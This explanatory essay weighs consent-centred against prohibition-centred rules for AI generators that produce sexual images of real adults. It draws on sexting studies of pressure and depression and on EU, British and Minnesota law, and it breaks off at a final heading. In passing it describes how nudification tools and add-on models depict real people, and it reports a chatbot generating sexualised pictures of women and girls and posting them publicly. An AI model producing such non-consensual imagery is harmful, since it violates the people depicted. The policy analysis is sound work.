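# Consent or Prohibition: What Sexting Research Suggests for AI Image Generators That Can Depict Real Adults Sexually

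## What are the two kinds of rule, and what do they govern?

Sexting is sending or receiving self-made sexual messages, photos or videos by phone or computer. Studies often find psychological harm where someone pressured the sender or a recipient passed the image on without permission, but not where both people wanted the exchange.

Image generators produce pictures from a written description, another picture or both, and many can now produce a realistic sexual picture of a real person who never posed for it. Legislators in Europe, Britain and the United States have begun to decide what to forbid. Some rules forbid a picture only if the person shown did not agree to it, while others forbid the picture or the software regardless of consent. Sexting research is relevant to this choice because it compares people who agreed to a sexual image with people who did not.

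### The terms

Researchers define sexting differently. According to *A review of mixed methods research on sexting*, Barrense-Dias and colleagues sorted the definitions by the action (sending, receiving or forwarding), the medium, the sexual content and the means of transmission. The action matters most here, because a study that counts forwarding as sexting groups a woman who sends her own picture with a man who forwards it to his friends, and its results cannot separate the two. The same review discusses Klettke and colleagues, who place sexting on a continuum from consensual to forced. *Understanding and Combatting Youth Experiences of Image-Based Sexual Harassment and Abuse*, from ASCL, a British association of school leaders, makes a sharper distinction, defining sexting as consensual exchange and unwanted images or unwanted requests for them as harassment.

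The definition at the top falls between these. It includes pressured sexting, or sending a sexual image of oneself because of insistence, threats or fear of losing someone. It excludes non-consensual sharing, or passing on a person's intimate image without permission, even if that person first sent it willingly.

Image-based sexual abuse is the wider category of making, taking, sharing or threatening to share intimate images of someone without consent. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) note in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* that the term replaced "revenge porn", which scholars had often criticised. Many people who share such images want money, status or a laugh rather than revenge. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) report in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that activists similarly object to the term "deepfake pornography", on the grounds that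 "pornography" falsely implies consent.

An intimate image shows a person's intimate parts or the person in sexual activity, but legal definitions differ. The Law Commission's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2022), a set of proposals from the independent body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, included breasts, buttocks or genitals covered only by underwear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes pictures that show neither intimate parts nor explicit activity. If software edits a photo of a clothed woman to show her in her underwear, the result is therefore an intimate image under the Law Commission's proposal but not under the EU regulation.

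A synthetic intimate image is an intimate image of an identifiable person that software made or altered, with or without that person's consent. The definition covers both cases because most of the literature has a name only for the abusive kind. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of forums where people exchange the means of making these images, defines its subject as images that someone generated without the depicted person's consent. That works for a study of abuse, but the question of whether consent should matter requires a term that also covers an intimate image a woman generates of herself.

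"Identifiable" covers more than a recognisable face. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, a person is identifiable if they or anyone else can tell who it is from the image, or if personal information appears with it, such as a name in a caption. The European regulation also requires the image to be realistic, which excludes cartoons and physically impossible bodies. Neither law covers a generated nude of someone who does not exist. A face swap is harder because it involves two people. Allen (2022), in *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse*, points out that the body usually belongs to an adult actress whose face the software erases. A rule that protects only the person whose face appears does not protect her.

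### How a generator comes to depict a real person

The easiest way to make a sexual image of a real person is to edit a photograph. Ding and colleagues report that a user with no technical skill can upload someone's yearbook or social media picture and get an "undressed" version within minutes. Software that does this is called a nudification tool, but users have also done it with general-purpose chatbots. It works even if the model has no record of who the person is.

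If a person is famous, typing their name can be enough for a generator to produce their face. Generators learn from enormous collections of captioned pictures, and when many captions attach one name to one face, the model associates the two. This works for actors and politicians but hardly ever for a neighbour.

If the model did not learn to depict someone, a user can train a small add-on model on pictures of that person. The add-on steers the larger model towards that person's face in any scene the user describes. People usually use these add-ons with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the maker's control. Ding and colleagues cite a count of almost 35,000 downloadable "deepfake" variants of such models, most of them sexual.

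Who could ask about consent depends on how the image is made. When a user uploads a photo to a website, the provider (the company or person that puts the system on the market or into service) handles the request and could demand some sign that the person shown has agreed. When a user types a famous name, the provider could refuse it. When someone runs an add-on on a home computer, no provider takes part.

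### Two kinds of rule, and a narrower one

A consent-centred rule allows an image if the adult it depicts agreed and forbids it otherwise. The new European prohibition is a rule of this kind. Since 2 December 2026, it has covered AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026).

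A prohibition-centred rule forbids a kind of image, act or tool whether or not the depicted person agreed. Minnesota's 2026 ban on nudification services, for example, has no exception for consent. Other prohibitions depend on what the image shows. Since 6 November 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to possess or publish pornography that realistically depicts strangulation, even if the performers were willing. But pure examples of either kind of rule are rarer than the labels suggest. The Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) guidance on the strangulation offence mentions a defence, subject to further conditions, for people who took part in the act themselves.

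The prohibition on sexual imagery of minors is not in dispute. It applies whether a camera or a generator produced the image, and nobody's consent can lift it. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) explains that generated material can also harm real children, because developers may have trained the model on images of abuse, and users may edit a real child's photograph or produce a recognisable likeness. The question here concerns adults, and studies of adolescents serve only as evidence about harm and about how rules work.

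A view between the two kinds of rule is that the law should regulate only sharing, with consent still as the test. The Law Commission took this position in 2022. It proposed an offence of taking or sharing an intimate image without consent and without a reasonable belief in consent, regardless of motive. The rule on sharing would cover altered and wholly generated images. Threatening to share an image would be a separate, more serious offence, even if the image did not exist. Making a synthetic image without sharing it would not be an offence. The Commission knew that people were making many such images, and cited one website for "stripping" photos of women that had received 38 million hits in eight months.

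The Commission's main reason against an offence of making these images was that most of the harm arises when someone shares the image or threatens to. According to Allen's account of the full report, the Commission also argued that a person who does not know a synthetic image exists suffers little or no harm from it. It considered secret photography different because that invades privacy more tangibly, even if the victim never finds out. It thought the harm of making a synthetic image was too small to justify how much an offence would interfere with the maker's freedom of expression.

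Allen thinks the Commission contradicted itself, because it also recommended that prosecutors should not have to prove harm in any intimate image case. To her, this suggests that the act itself is wrong, in which case the victim's not knowing about the image does not excuse the maker. This objection is weaker than it looks, since the Commission dropped proof of harm largely because requiring it would burden victims and make prosecutions fail. A legislature can also criminalise conduct that usually causes harm without requiring proof of harm in each case. Allen's better argument is that anyone who makes such a file creates a risk that it will leak or that a hacker will take it, and the person depicted bears that risk without having accepted it. Parliament has since gone further than the Commission advised. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought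 into force, on 6 February 2026, an offence of creating such an image of an adult, or asking someone else to, again with consent as the test.

### Where a rule can act

The sharing-only view shows that whether agreement counts and at what point the rule applies are separate choices. Ding and colleagues map eleven kinds of technology behind non-consensual synthetic images, from training datasets to payment processors. Four points are enough to compare rules.

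**Rules about the tool** bind the provider, and sometimes those who advertise or distribute the software, before any particular image exists. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue a provider whose image generator someone used for such material, if the provider had no reasonable safeguards in place. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) advises police on Britain's new offences of making or supplying the generators themselves. Since no one has been depicted yet, a court has no one's consent to examine, and consent can matter only if the product's design includes a step at which someone has to show it.

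A rule on making images binds the user who generates the image, which depicts a particular person who did or did not agree to it. Ding and colleagues observe that several American states have made creation a crime without clearly defining who counts as the creator, so it may be uncertain whether the word covers the company behind the model as well as the user. Enforcement is also awkward because the file may never leave a private device, and the person in it may never hear of it.

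Most people first learn that a sexual image of them exists when it is shared. Minnesota had a consent-based rule on sharing two years before its ban on tools. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *617.262 Minnesota Statutes 2024* (2024) makes it a crime to disseminate a sexual deepfake when the sharer knows, or reasonably should know, that the depicted person did not consent to the dissemination. Consent to the making of the image is therefore not enough. The Law Commission likewise treated consent as covering only the particular act of taking or sharing.

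Once an image is online, a rule can require the platform to remove it. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act gives American platforms 48 hours to do so after a report. By then the depicted person has usually come forward and can say whether she agreed.

Evidence about consent therefore improves between the tool and the removal of an image, while the amount of harm a rule can still prevent falls. American states have mostly legislated between those two points. Of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues read, the great majority target individuals who create, solicit or spread the images, and only five explicitly target technology companies. Generation and distribution can also happen in one step, as in December 2025, when the chatbot Grok generated sexualised pictures of women and girls on request and posted them in public replies on X.

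### Four cases

In case A, an adult woman uses a generator to make an intimate image of herself. In case B, her partner makes one of her with her recorded agreement. In case C, an acquaintance makes one from her holiday photos without asking her and keeps it to himself. In case D, he posts it.

| Case | Consent-centred rule | Prohibition-centred rule | Sharing-only view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. She generates an image of herself | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
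| B. Her partner generates one with her recorded agreement | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| C. An acquaintance generates one without asking and keeps it | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| D. The acquaintance posts it | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The rule in the prohibition column bans all synthetic intimate images of identifiable adults. Minnesota's ban covers only tools. It applies to whoever owns or controls the service, so the woman in case A would break no law herself but would find no lawful service to use. The ban does not cover the posting in case D, so the state still needs its older law against dissemination there.

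Nobody defends the acquaintance who posts the image. The sharing-only view disagrees with the other two about the image he keeps to himself, and the dispute is over whether a person can be wronged without knowing it. The consent and prohibition views differ on the woman and her partner. A ban denies them something they both wanted, so its defenders have to show that it protects the woman in cases C and D in a way that a consent-centred rule could not.

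One practical fact supports them. In cases A, B and C, a provider can receive exactly the same request, with one photograph of a clothed woman and one instruction to undress her. The photograph does not show whether she is the person typing, has agreed, or does not know about the request.

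## What does sexting research show about consent and harm?

A consent-centred rule is based on the assumption that a sexual image affects the person in it differently if they agreed to it. Sexting research can test that assumption, though most participants are teenagers. When researchers call a teenager's sexting "consensual", they mean only that nobody pressured the teenager into it. Sexual imagery of minors is prohibited regardless.

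### Studies that counted all sexting together

Most early surveys compared people who sexted with people who did not. *Association of Sexting with Sexual Behaviors and Mental Health among Adolescents*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Mori, Temple and colleagues, combined 23 studies of 41,723 participants under 18. Teenagers who sexted had 1.79 times the odds of anxiety or depression (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.28), based on seven of the studies. The associations between sexting and the outcomes studied were stronger in younger teenagers than in older ones.

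Odds are the number of people who have a condition divided by the number who do not. If 20 of every 100 teenagers who do not sext are depressed, their odds of depression are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 1.79 would then mean that about 31 of every 100 who sext are depressed.

That is a large gap, but sexting may not be the cause. The same meta-analysis found odds ratios of 3.78 for alcohol use and 3.48 for drug use, and few people think sexting causes teenagers to drink. Some teenagers probably start several risky or adult behaviours early, and whatever sets them apart may also affect their mood. *Sexting, Mental Health, and Victimization Among Adolescents* (Gassó, Klettke and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 14 publications on sexting and depressive symptoms, and 12 reported a positive association. It also describes a study of 937 Texas teenagers by Temple and colleagues, in which those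 who had sent naked pictures scored higher on depression. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for sexual experience, age, gender, ethnicity and parents' education.

A pooled figure can mislead even without any such background differences. In an invented population, 20% of people who do not sext are depressed. Another 100 people do sext, 80 willingly and 20 under pressure. Willing sexting does not affect mood, so 20% of the 80, or 16 people, are depressed. Among the 20 under pressure, 45%, or 9 people, are depressed. A researcher who asks only "Do you sext?" finds 25 depressed people among the 100 sexters. Their odds of depression are 25 to 75, compared with 20 to 80 for everyone else, which gives an odds ratio of 1.33. She could report that sexters have a third higher odds of depression, although the four-fifths who sext willingly are no more depressed than people who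 do not sext. If she had separated the two groups, she would have found an odds ratio of 1 for willing sexting and about 3.3 for pressured sexting.

A mixture like this could explain the 1.79 in the meta-analysis if, at the same invented rates, about 44 of the 100 sexters were under pressure. That is a lot, but some samples contain more. The pooled figure fits other explanations equally well, though. If all 100 sexters had a 25% rate of depression and pressure made no difference, the odds ratio would still be 1.33. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only by asking participants about consent.

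### Studies that asked about consent

The clearest contrast comes from *How Are Consensual, Non-Consensual, and Pressured Sexting Linked to Depression and Self-Harm?* (Wachs, Wright and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 2,506 students aged 13 to 16 at eight high schools outside a large city in the American Midwest. Three questions measured how often in the past 30 days a student had willingly sent flirtatious texts, explicit messages or nude pictures. Two covered whether friends or a partner had forced the student to sext, and six covered passing on or posting sexual pictures of other people, most of which specified "without his/her consent". The students also completed a 20-item depression scale and a 22-item list of self-harming behaviours.

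Pressured sexting was associated with depressive symptoms (β = 0.30) and self-harm (β = 0.27). A β of 0.30 means that students who scored one standard deviation higher on pressure scored 0.30 standard deviations higher on depression, with the other variables held constant. For consensual sexting, β was 0.03 for depressive symptoms and 0.08 for self-harm, and neither differed significantly from zero. The link between pressure and depression was stronger for girls than for boys.

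Sharing other people's pictures was also associated with depressive symptoms (β = 0.27) and self-harm (β = 0.23). These results describe the students who did the sharing. Wachs and colleagues refer in their conclusion to negative outcomes in victims, but they did not ask students whether anyone had shared their own pictures.

The measures of willing and pressured sexting also aren't directly comparable. The consensual scale averages flirtatious texting with nude pictures, while the pressure questions use the word "forced". Some of the difference between 0.03 and 0.30 could therefore come from comparing a mild behaviour with a severe experience.

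Lu, Baumler and Temple (2021) used more closely matched questions in *Multiple Forms of Sexting and Associations with Psychosocial Health in Early Adolescents*. They asked 2,199 pupils aged 14 or under in southeast Texas whether they had ever sent a nude picture of themselves after being pressured, and whether they had ever sent one without pressure. They also asked about four other experiences. The table shows how each of the six experiences was related to depressive symptoms, before and after adjusting for the other five, age, gender, ethnicity and participation in a dating violence programme.

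| Experience | Pupils reporting it | Raw correlation with depression | Adjusted coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asked them for a picture | 18.5% | 0.23 | 0.118 |
| Received an unsolicited picture | 20.5% | 0.19 | 0.093 |
| Sent one under pressure | 3.7% | 0.13 | 0.051 (not significant) |
| Forwarded one without permission | 2.6% | 0.12 | 0.055 (not significant) |
| Sent one willingly | 3.7% | 0.10 | −0.001 (not significant) |
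| Asked someone for a picture | 4.5% | 0.10 | 0.024 (not significant) |

The raw correlation for willing senders corresponds to depression scores about half a standard deviation above everyone else's. It was only 0.10 because so few pupils were in this group. The correlation disappeared after adjustment. Lu and colleagues think pressured sexting had produced it, since many of the willing senders had also sent a picture under pressure at some other time.

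This study is often cited alongside the one by Wachs and colleagues, but it did not replicate their finding on depression. After adjustment, pressured sending had no significant link with depression or anxiety. It was linked only to hostility (0.044) and aggressive temperament (0.061), and willing sending had an only somewhat weaker link to aggressive temperament (0.041). Depression was associated with unwanted sexting requests and unsolicited pictures from others. These results support a broader version of the consent finding, in which the harm comes from what other people impose, more than they support a simple contrast between pressured and willing senders.

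Klettke and colleagues reported a similar division in a 2019 study of 444 young adults. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, sending or receiving sexts had no relationship with mental health overall, but sending them under coercion and receiving unwanted ones were associated with more depression, anxiety and stress and with lower self-esteem. The news site Inverse reported that about 22% of the women and 23% of the men in the study had sent a sext under coercion, and that 48.3% of the women and 24.6% of the men had received an unwanted one. Men who received unwanted sexts reported more distress than women who did.

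*Happy or Unhappy?* (Sciacca, Mazzone and colleagues, 2024) also examined receiving, asking 728 Swedish students aged 12 to 19 whether they had received a sexual picture they were happy to get and whether they had received one they did not want. Receiving unwanted pictures was linked to more depressive symptoms and lower self-esteem in both sexes. Receiving welcome pictures was not linked to either among girls, but boys who received more of them had somewhat more depressive symptoms.

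Another exception comes from a study by Frankel and colleagues, which Gassó and colleagues describe. It measured consensual and non-consensual sexting separately among 6,021 American students in grades 9 to 12. Non-consensual sexting was more common among students with serious depressive symptoms, suicide attempts or self-harm, consistent with the other studies. But consensual sexting was also associated with depressive symptoms and past suicide attempts, especially among boys. The sample was more than twice the size of either 2021 study, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of small numbers. It may reflect the same background differences that Temple and colleagues adjusted for in their Texas study, or consensual sexting may carry some risk of its own.

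### Does the lack of consent cause the harm?

All of these comparisons are cross-sectional. The researchers asked about sexting and mood at the same time, so a link between pressure and depression could arise in several ways. Wachs and colleagues mention that young people who are already struggling may have fewer ways to cope with pressure to sext. Someone who feels low may also remember an ambiguous exchange as pressured.

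Pressured sexting may also be a sign of a relationship that is abusive in other ways. Cornelius, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Consensual Sexting among College Students*, found that students whose partners had coerced them into sexting also reported more psychological, physical and sexual aggression from partners. That aggression, rather than the sexting, could account for the distress. The best evidence against this explanation comes from a study by Ross, Drouin and Coupe, which Cornelius and colleagues summarise. People who had experienced partner aggression, sexual coercion and sexting coercion together had more severe psychological problems than those who had experienced partner aggression alone. Parti, Sanders and Englander (2022), in *Sexting at an Early Age*, add that sexting coercion and sexual coercion were each independently related to symptoms in that study. Coerced sexting therefore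 seems to add to the effects of other abuse, though a correlation cannot show which came first.

Studies that question the same people more than once should give better evidence. *Longitudinal Sexting Research* (2023), a systematic review, found 24 such studies with 21,658 participants. Eight dealt with mental health. In four of these, sexting did not predict later depression or anxiety. One that followed 500 American middle-school pupils for a year found that it did, and two others found that depression at the start predicted later sexting. The reviewers called the evidence on mental health mixed and noted that few of the 24 studies had separated consensual from non-consensual sexting.

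They suggested that age might explain the disagreement. Participants averaged about 23 years old in the studies that found no link over time and about 13 in those that found one. That fits the meta-analysis by Mori and colleagues, which found stronger associations among younger teenagers. But the average of 23 depends heavily on one German panel whose members averaged 41, and two of the four studies that found no link followed teenagers of about 16. The age pattern is therefore too inconsistent to show that sexting is safe for adults.

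*Sexting and Mental Health in Adolescence* (2024), by Lars Roar Frøyland and colleagues, used a stronger design, with three annual surveys of 3,000 Norwegian teenagers and a statistical model that separated lasting differences between people from changes within each person. As in earlier research, teenagers who sexted more also tended to be more depressed. But teenagers who sexted more than was usual for them were not more depressed than usual a year later. Among girls, conduct problems such as stealing or bullying predicted more sexting later.

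The questionnaire did not distinguish consensual from non-consensual sexting. Frøyland told Dolan (2024), in *Sexting doesn't lead to mental health problems in teens, study finds*, that he could not rule out harm from the non-consensual kind, but that he thought the strength of the design outweighed this problem. He is probably right about whether sexting as a whole drives depression, but the gap is serious for the question of consent, because pooling the two kinds can hide harm to people who were pressured or attribute it to people who were not. If one sexter in five is pressured and only they are affected, the average effect across all sexters is a fifth of the effect on them. The Norwegian result is therefore better evidence about willing sexting than about pressure, provided that most of the sexting was willing. It is also weak evidence about distress that lasts for weeks or months, because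 the surveys were a year apart.

### Does consent make sexting harmless?

The finding that consensual sexting has no link with distress is a null result, so there may be no effect or the study may have been unable to detect one. Lu and colleagues' sample included 81 pupils who had willingly sent a picture. About half of them had also sent one under pressure, which leaves roughly 40 who had only done so willingly. The researchers concede that the small groups may have contributed to their non-significant results.

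Wachs and colleagues had a large sample, but their estimate for consensual sexting was imprecise. They report a β of 0.03 for depression (p = 0.886), which implies a standard error of about 0.2 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to 0.4. The data are therefore compatible with consensual sexting having no effect, but also with an effect as large as the 0.30 they found for pressured sexting.

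Adjustment can also hide an effect. Lu and colleagues adjusted for whether pupils had been asked for pictures or had received unsolicited ones. If willingly sending a picture leads other people to ask for pictures, those requests are one way sending it could cause harm, and the adjustment removes them from the result. But pupils who get many requests may instead be more likely to send a picture, in which case the adjustment was correct. A single survey cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

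The same caution applies to null results about coercion. One of the four longitudinal studies that found no later effect on depression or anxiety followed 143 Canadian women aged 18 to 25 for four months. It measured pressured sexting as part of a wider category of online sexual aggression, which did not predict later depression, anxiety or stress. Few readers would conclude from such a small, short study that online sexual aggression is harmless, and they should be as careful with null results about willing sexting.

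Several studies support the consent finding. Willing sexting showed no link with depression among the Midwestern students, and none after adjustment among the Texas pupils. Klettke and colleagues found none for sending overall, and Sciacca and colleagues found none for girls who welcomed the pictures they received. Each null result is weak, but together they are stronger evidence, particularly when the same samples show a link for unwanted experiences. A large harm from willing sexting is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible. The results from Frankel and colleagues and from the Swedish boys are reasons to keep looking for it.

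### Agreeing without wanting to

Some people agree to sext when they do not want to, which researchers call "unwanted but consensual" sexting. They fit neither category in surveys that divide sexting into consensual and pressured. Drouin and Tobin surveyed 155 undergraduates in committed relationships and found that 52.3% had done this with a committed partner, according to Molloy's *Young people are sexting* (2014). Most gave flirtation, foreplay, intimacy or a partner's needs as the reason. Women were more likely than men to agree because they were anxious about the relationship.

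Cornelius and colleagues found much the same among 536 American college students, selected because they said they had sent at least one consensual sexual picture or video as adults. Yet 49.2% said they had at some time agreed to send one when they did not want to. In their most recent consensual sexting relationship, 41.8% said they had felt some pressure to send the first picture, and almost 28% said they had felt at least a little coerced. Men and women did not differ on these questions.

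The amount of pressure researchers find also depends on what they count as pressure. Parti and colleagues asked 999 American college students about their sexting in middle and high school, and let them choose among five answers about pressure instead of just yes or no.

| Pressure felt to sext | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 68.4% |
| From themselves | 18.1% | 7.0% |
| Friendly | 26.0% | 22.8% |
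| Pestering | 25.4% | 0.9% |
| Very negative | 7.9% | 0.9% |

More than three-quarters of the women who had sexted had done so under some form of pressure, but the share falls to a third if only pestering or worse counts. For men, it falls from about 32% to about 2%. A yes/no question about pressure leaves each respondent to decide what counts, so a woman who gave in to friendly persuasion could truthfully answer either way.

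Researchers disagree about whether the harmful kind of sexting in Klettke's 2019 study was consensual. Lu and colleagues describe it as sending "under coercion", while Gassó and colleagues, whose review Klettke co-wrote, call it unwanted but consensual. If it was coerced, the study shows that coercion is associated with distress. If it was consensual, the study shows that distress can accompany sexting to which a person agreed, so consent in the sense of saying yes would not be enough to prevent harm.

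This objection has a partial answer. If many "consensual" sexters agreed reluctantly, the consensual groups in these surveys include people who should be worse off, which should raise the groups' average distress. Surveys that still find no link between consensual sexting and distress may therefore understate how harmless fully willing sexting is. But this depends on the surveys being able to detect the reluctant people's distress, and their estimates were too imprecise to guarantee that. The answer also concedes that harmful sexting may be best distinguished from harmless sexting by whether people wanted the exchange, which their saying yes doesn't establish.

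Research on motives suggests the same thing. PsyPost reported a study of young adults in which those who sent sexts for intimacy and pleasure were more satisfied with their sex lives, while those who did it to avoid losing a partner were less satisfied. Sending a picture out of that fear counts as pressured sexting, even if nobody made a threat. But the evidence is limited. In a doctoral thesis on 267 emerging adults, Le (2021) observed that almost no research connects the outcomes of sexting with people's reasons for doing it, and that the few studies that do focus on coercion.

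A rule can cover whether a person agreed and whether anyone threatened or pestered her, but it can't easily cover why she agreed or whether she would have preferred not to. The research therefore supports treating pressure as a defect in consent, but no test of agreement would catch all the distress.

### Willing sending, then forwarding

A sext sent willingly can also be forwarded without the sender's consent. Mori, Cooke and colleagues (2020), in *The Prevalence of Sexting Behaviors Among Emerging Adults*, combined 50 studies of 18,122 people aged 18 to 28. They found that 38.3% had sent a sext, 41.5% had received one, and 15.0% had forwarded one without consent. The forwarding figure comes from only seven studies, and its confidence interval runs from 6.9% to 23.2%.

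The 15% are people who forwarded a sext. The share of senders whose pictures were forwarded could be higher or lower, because one person may forward several people's pictures, and several people may forward the same one. Surveys of victims also miss anyone who never found out. According to MDedge's *Teens are all about the sexting*, 12% of under-18s had forwarded a sext without consent, and 8% knew that someone had forwarded theirs.

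Studies of sexting and mood rarely track what happened to the picture after it was sent. Wachs and colleagues define consensual sexting as voluntary and not followed by unauthorised forwarding, but their three questions cover only the sending. If a girl willingly sent her boyfriend a picture and he showed it to his friends without her consent, she would still count as a consensual sexter, and her distress at his showing it would count as a harm of consensual sexting. This could explain part of the link that Frankel and colleagues found, though nobody has shown that it does.

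Longitudinal studies give some idea of the risk to willing senders. *Longitudinal Sexting Research* describes an American study of 776 high school students in which those who sexted at the start were more likely to be cyberbullied later, and a Spanish study of 1,497 younger teenagers with the same result. In both, victims of cyberbullying were also more likely to sext later. Another Spanish study, of 624 students, found no link between sexting and cyberbullying, and it found less ordinary bullying among those who had sexted, perhaps because popular teenagers sext more. The German panel, of 586 people aged 14 to 64, was the only relevant study that included many older adults. Participants who sent sexual messages or pictures of themselves, or posed in an intimate way on social media, were more likely to report online sexual victimisation a year later, but their wellbeing did not change measurably.

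Willingly taking a sexual picture creates the risk that it will leak, and an adult deciding whether to send one has reason to consider that. But the risk does not show that the sender's consent was irrelevant to the harm. When a picture leaks, it has done no known damage while it stayed with the person she chose, and the damage begins when that person or someone else ignores the limits of her agreement. Minnesota's dissemination law draws the line in the same place by testing for consent to the sharing itself.

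*Longitudinal Sexting Research* summarises earlier studies in which victims of non-consensual sharing were more likely to suffer blackmail, bullying, depression or anxiety, trauma and suicidal thoughts. This is more direct evidence about victims than the study by Wachs and colleagues, which measured the sharers. Most of the work still compares victims with other people at one point in time, so the depression may have come first. But that objection is weaker here than it is for pressure to sext. Low mood may make it harder to resist a demanding partner, but it does not so easily explain why someone else forwarded a picture.

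### How much of this concerns adults?

There is good evidence that sexual images are associated with distress when someone forces, imposes or leaks them. The association appears in American, Swedish and other samples, in both sexes, and with several different measures. How much of the distress is caused by the lack of consent is less certain, but other explanations do not account for it well, especially when someone shared a picture without the sender's knowledge. The claim that consent makes sexting harmless has weaker support, because it rests on null results from small groups or imprecise estimates, and on surveys that count people who agreed reluctantly as consenting.

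A consent-centred rule for adults does not depend on sexting being good for them, since adults may do many things that carry some risk. Supporters of a prohibition-centred rule, however, need evidence that sexting harms willing participants if they want to justify the rule on that ground. The pooled studies do not provide that evidence, because their odds ratio of 1.79 combines willing and pressured sexting and leaves the direction of causation open.

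Applying these findings to adults requires a further inference, because the meta-analysis of mental health covered only people under 18 and the two 2021 studies that separated kinds of sexting had no participants over 16. The associations in the meta-analysis were strongest among younger teenagers. This suggests adults may fare better, but it does not show how much better or whether consent makes the same difference to them.

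In most existing studies of adults, researchers ask sexters how they feel about sexting. Cornelius and colleagues cite a survey by Döring and Mohseni in which adults who had sexted reported clearly more positive than negative effects, and half reported no negative effects at all. *Safe sexting, sexual orientation, and gender* cites two studies in which university students who had sexted consensually did not commonly report shame or similar consequences. These answers are some evidence about harm, because adults can judge their own experience better than researchers can with a depression scale. But people who regret sexting may stop or decline to take part in a survey about it, and those who had bad experiences may not describe them as consensual.

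Comparisons with people who do not sext are less favorable. In a study of cohabiting Americans and Canadians that Cornelius and colleagues also describe, frequent sexters were no more satisfied with their relationships than people who did not sext, and they reported more conflict and felt less secure with their partners. Insecure people may sext to hold on to a partner, so this does not show that sexting damaged the relationships. In Cornelius and colleagues' own sample, women reported more unpleasant consequences, such as shame or lower relationship satisfaction, after a consensual sext than men did. Students with a history of physical or sexual aggression from a partner also reported more of these consequences than other students. Everyone in that sample had sexted, so it cannot show whether they were worse off than people who had not.

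Most of these adults were also students aged about 20, and many took part for course credit. Few were older, married or selling sexual images of themselves. The reviewers classed the samples in three of the 2023 review's 24 longitudinal studies as young adult or adult throughout, but one of those three studies recruited from the age of 13 and another from 14. Only the Canadian study, which followed 143 women for four months, had exclusively adult participants.

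## What happened when rules on sexting ignored consent?

Teenagers who sent sexual pictures of themselves by phone in the 2000s were breaking laws that legislators had written against adults who exploit children. Those laws ignore consent, so they show how a rule based on prohibition works in practice, including how it affects the people legislators meant to protect.

### One offence for sender and forwarder

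*Sexting and Privacy Violations* (Hasinoff, 2017) explains that American state and federal laws did not distinguish between a girl who willingly sent her boyfriend a picture and a person who maliciously passed it on. Australian law was similar. *Sexting, consent and young people’s ethics* (Albury and Crawford, 2012) describes how it would apply in one classroom. A girl who photographs herself and sends the picture to a boy has produced and distributed child pornography. The boy and any classmates who forward it have possessed and distributed it. A teacher who receives a copy could face a possession charge.

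Wolak, Finkelhor and Mitchell (2012), in *How often are teens arrested for sexting?*, surveyed 2,712 American law enforcement agencies and interviewed investigators about 675 cases from 2008 and 2009. They estimated that police handled 3,477 cases nationally in those two years.

| Kind of case | Share of cases | Arrest rate |
|---|---|---|
| An adult was involved | 36% | 62% |
| Only minors, with malicious, non-consensual or abusive behaviour | 31% | 36% |
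| Only minors, with nothing aggravating | about 33% | 18% |

The last row represents roughly 1,150 cases. This was far from mass prosecution, and sex offender registration followed in only a few unusual cases, but police still made about 200 arrests over pictures that involved no adult and no abuse. Nearly two-thirds of the abusive cases among minors ended without an arrest, so a law that covered everyone did not reliably lead to arrests of those who forwarded pictures either.

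Police in Queensland gave many more young people a milder sanction. The Queensland Sentencing Advisory Council's *Sentencing Spotlight on… child exploitation material offences* (2017) reports that police diverted 1,470 people under 17 from court between July 2006 and June 2016, mostly for sexting. The number rose from 28 in the first year to 331 in the last, and 93% of the 1,470 received a formal caution. Girls made up 45% of this group, whereas only 1.5% of the offenders sentenced in court were female. The council does not report how many of the girls had photographed only themselves, but this difference suggests that many had. According to the Police Foundation, a British think tank, police in England and Wales recorded girls as victims three times as often as boys, but as suspects equally often.

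### Warnings aimed at the sender

School policies and public campaigns told everyone not to sext. Researchers have written most about *Megan's Story*, a two-minute film that the Australian Federal Police and their partners released in 2010. A schoolgirl sends a boy a picture of herself, the picture spreads around the class, and the teacher receives it and looks at her in disappointment. A voice-over tells viewers to "think again" about what happens to their images. Nobody who forwards the picture faces any consequences. Albury and Crawford cite a blogger who compared the film to a drink-driving advertisement in which a car hits a pedestrian and the caption tells pedestrians to watch where they walk.

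Salter, Crofts and Lee, in *Beyond Criminalisation and Responsibilisation*, contrast Megan's film with a British one from the same programme. In the British film, a boy called Matt sends pictures to someone he believes is a teenage girl, and the man behind the account blackmails him. The film treats Matt as innocent and encourages victims to go to the police. Part of the difference is that Matt, unlike Megan, was deceived. But someone broke Megan's trust too, and her film doesn't show him deciding to do it. The programme's other materials were better. The teachers' guide raised peer pressure and the role of bystanders, and the website stressed the responsibility of people who forward pictures. Even so, in *Young people seek ethical, legal clarity on sexting*, Albury reports the views of teenagers who thought such material overplayed shame and underplayed young men's legal and ethical responsibilities.

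Punishing the forwarder harshly did not necessarily stop people from blaming the person pictured. Hasinoff describes an 18-year-old American who sent explicit photos of his ex-girlfriend to her family, friends and teachers. He pleaded guilty to transmitting child pornography and had to register as a sex offender. Most of the national coverage sympathised with him, and much of it blamed her for having taken the pictures. One network's list of the "serious consequences" of sexting included only his legal penalties. Hasinoff thinks registration was too harsh and blaming the girl was unfair. This is one case, but it shows a drawback of prosecuting a betrayal as the wrong crime, because people who rejected the label of child pornographer tended to excuse what he had done to her as well.

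### Deterrence and reporting

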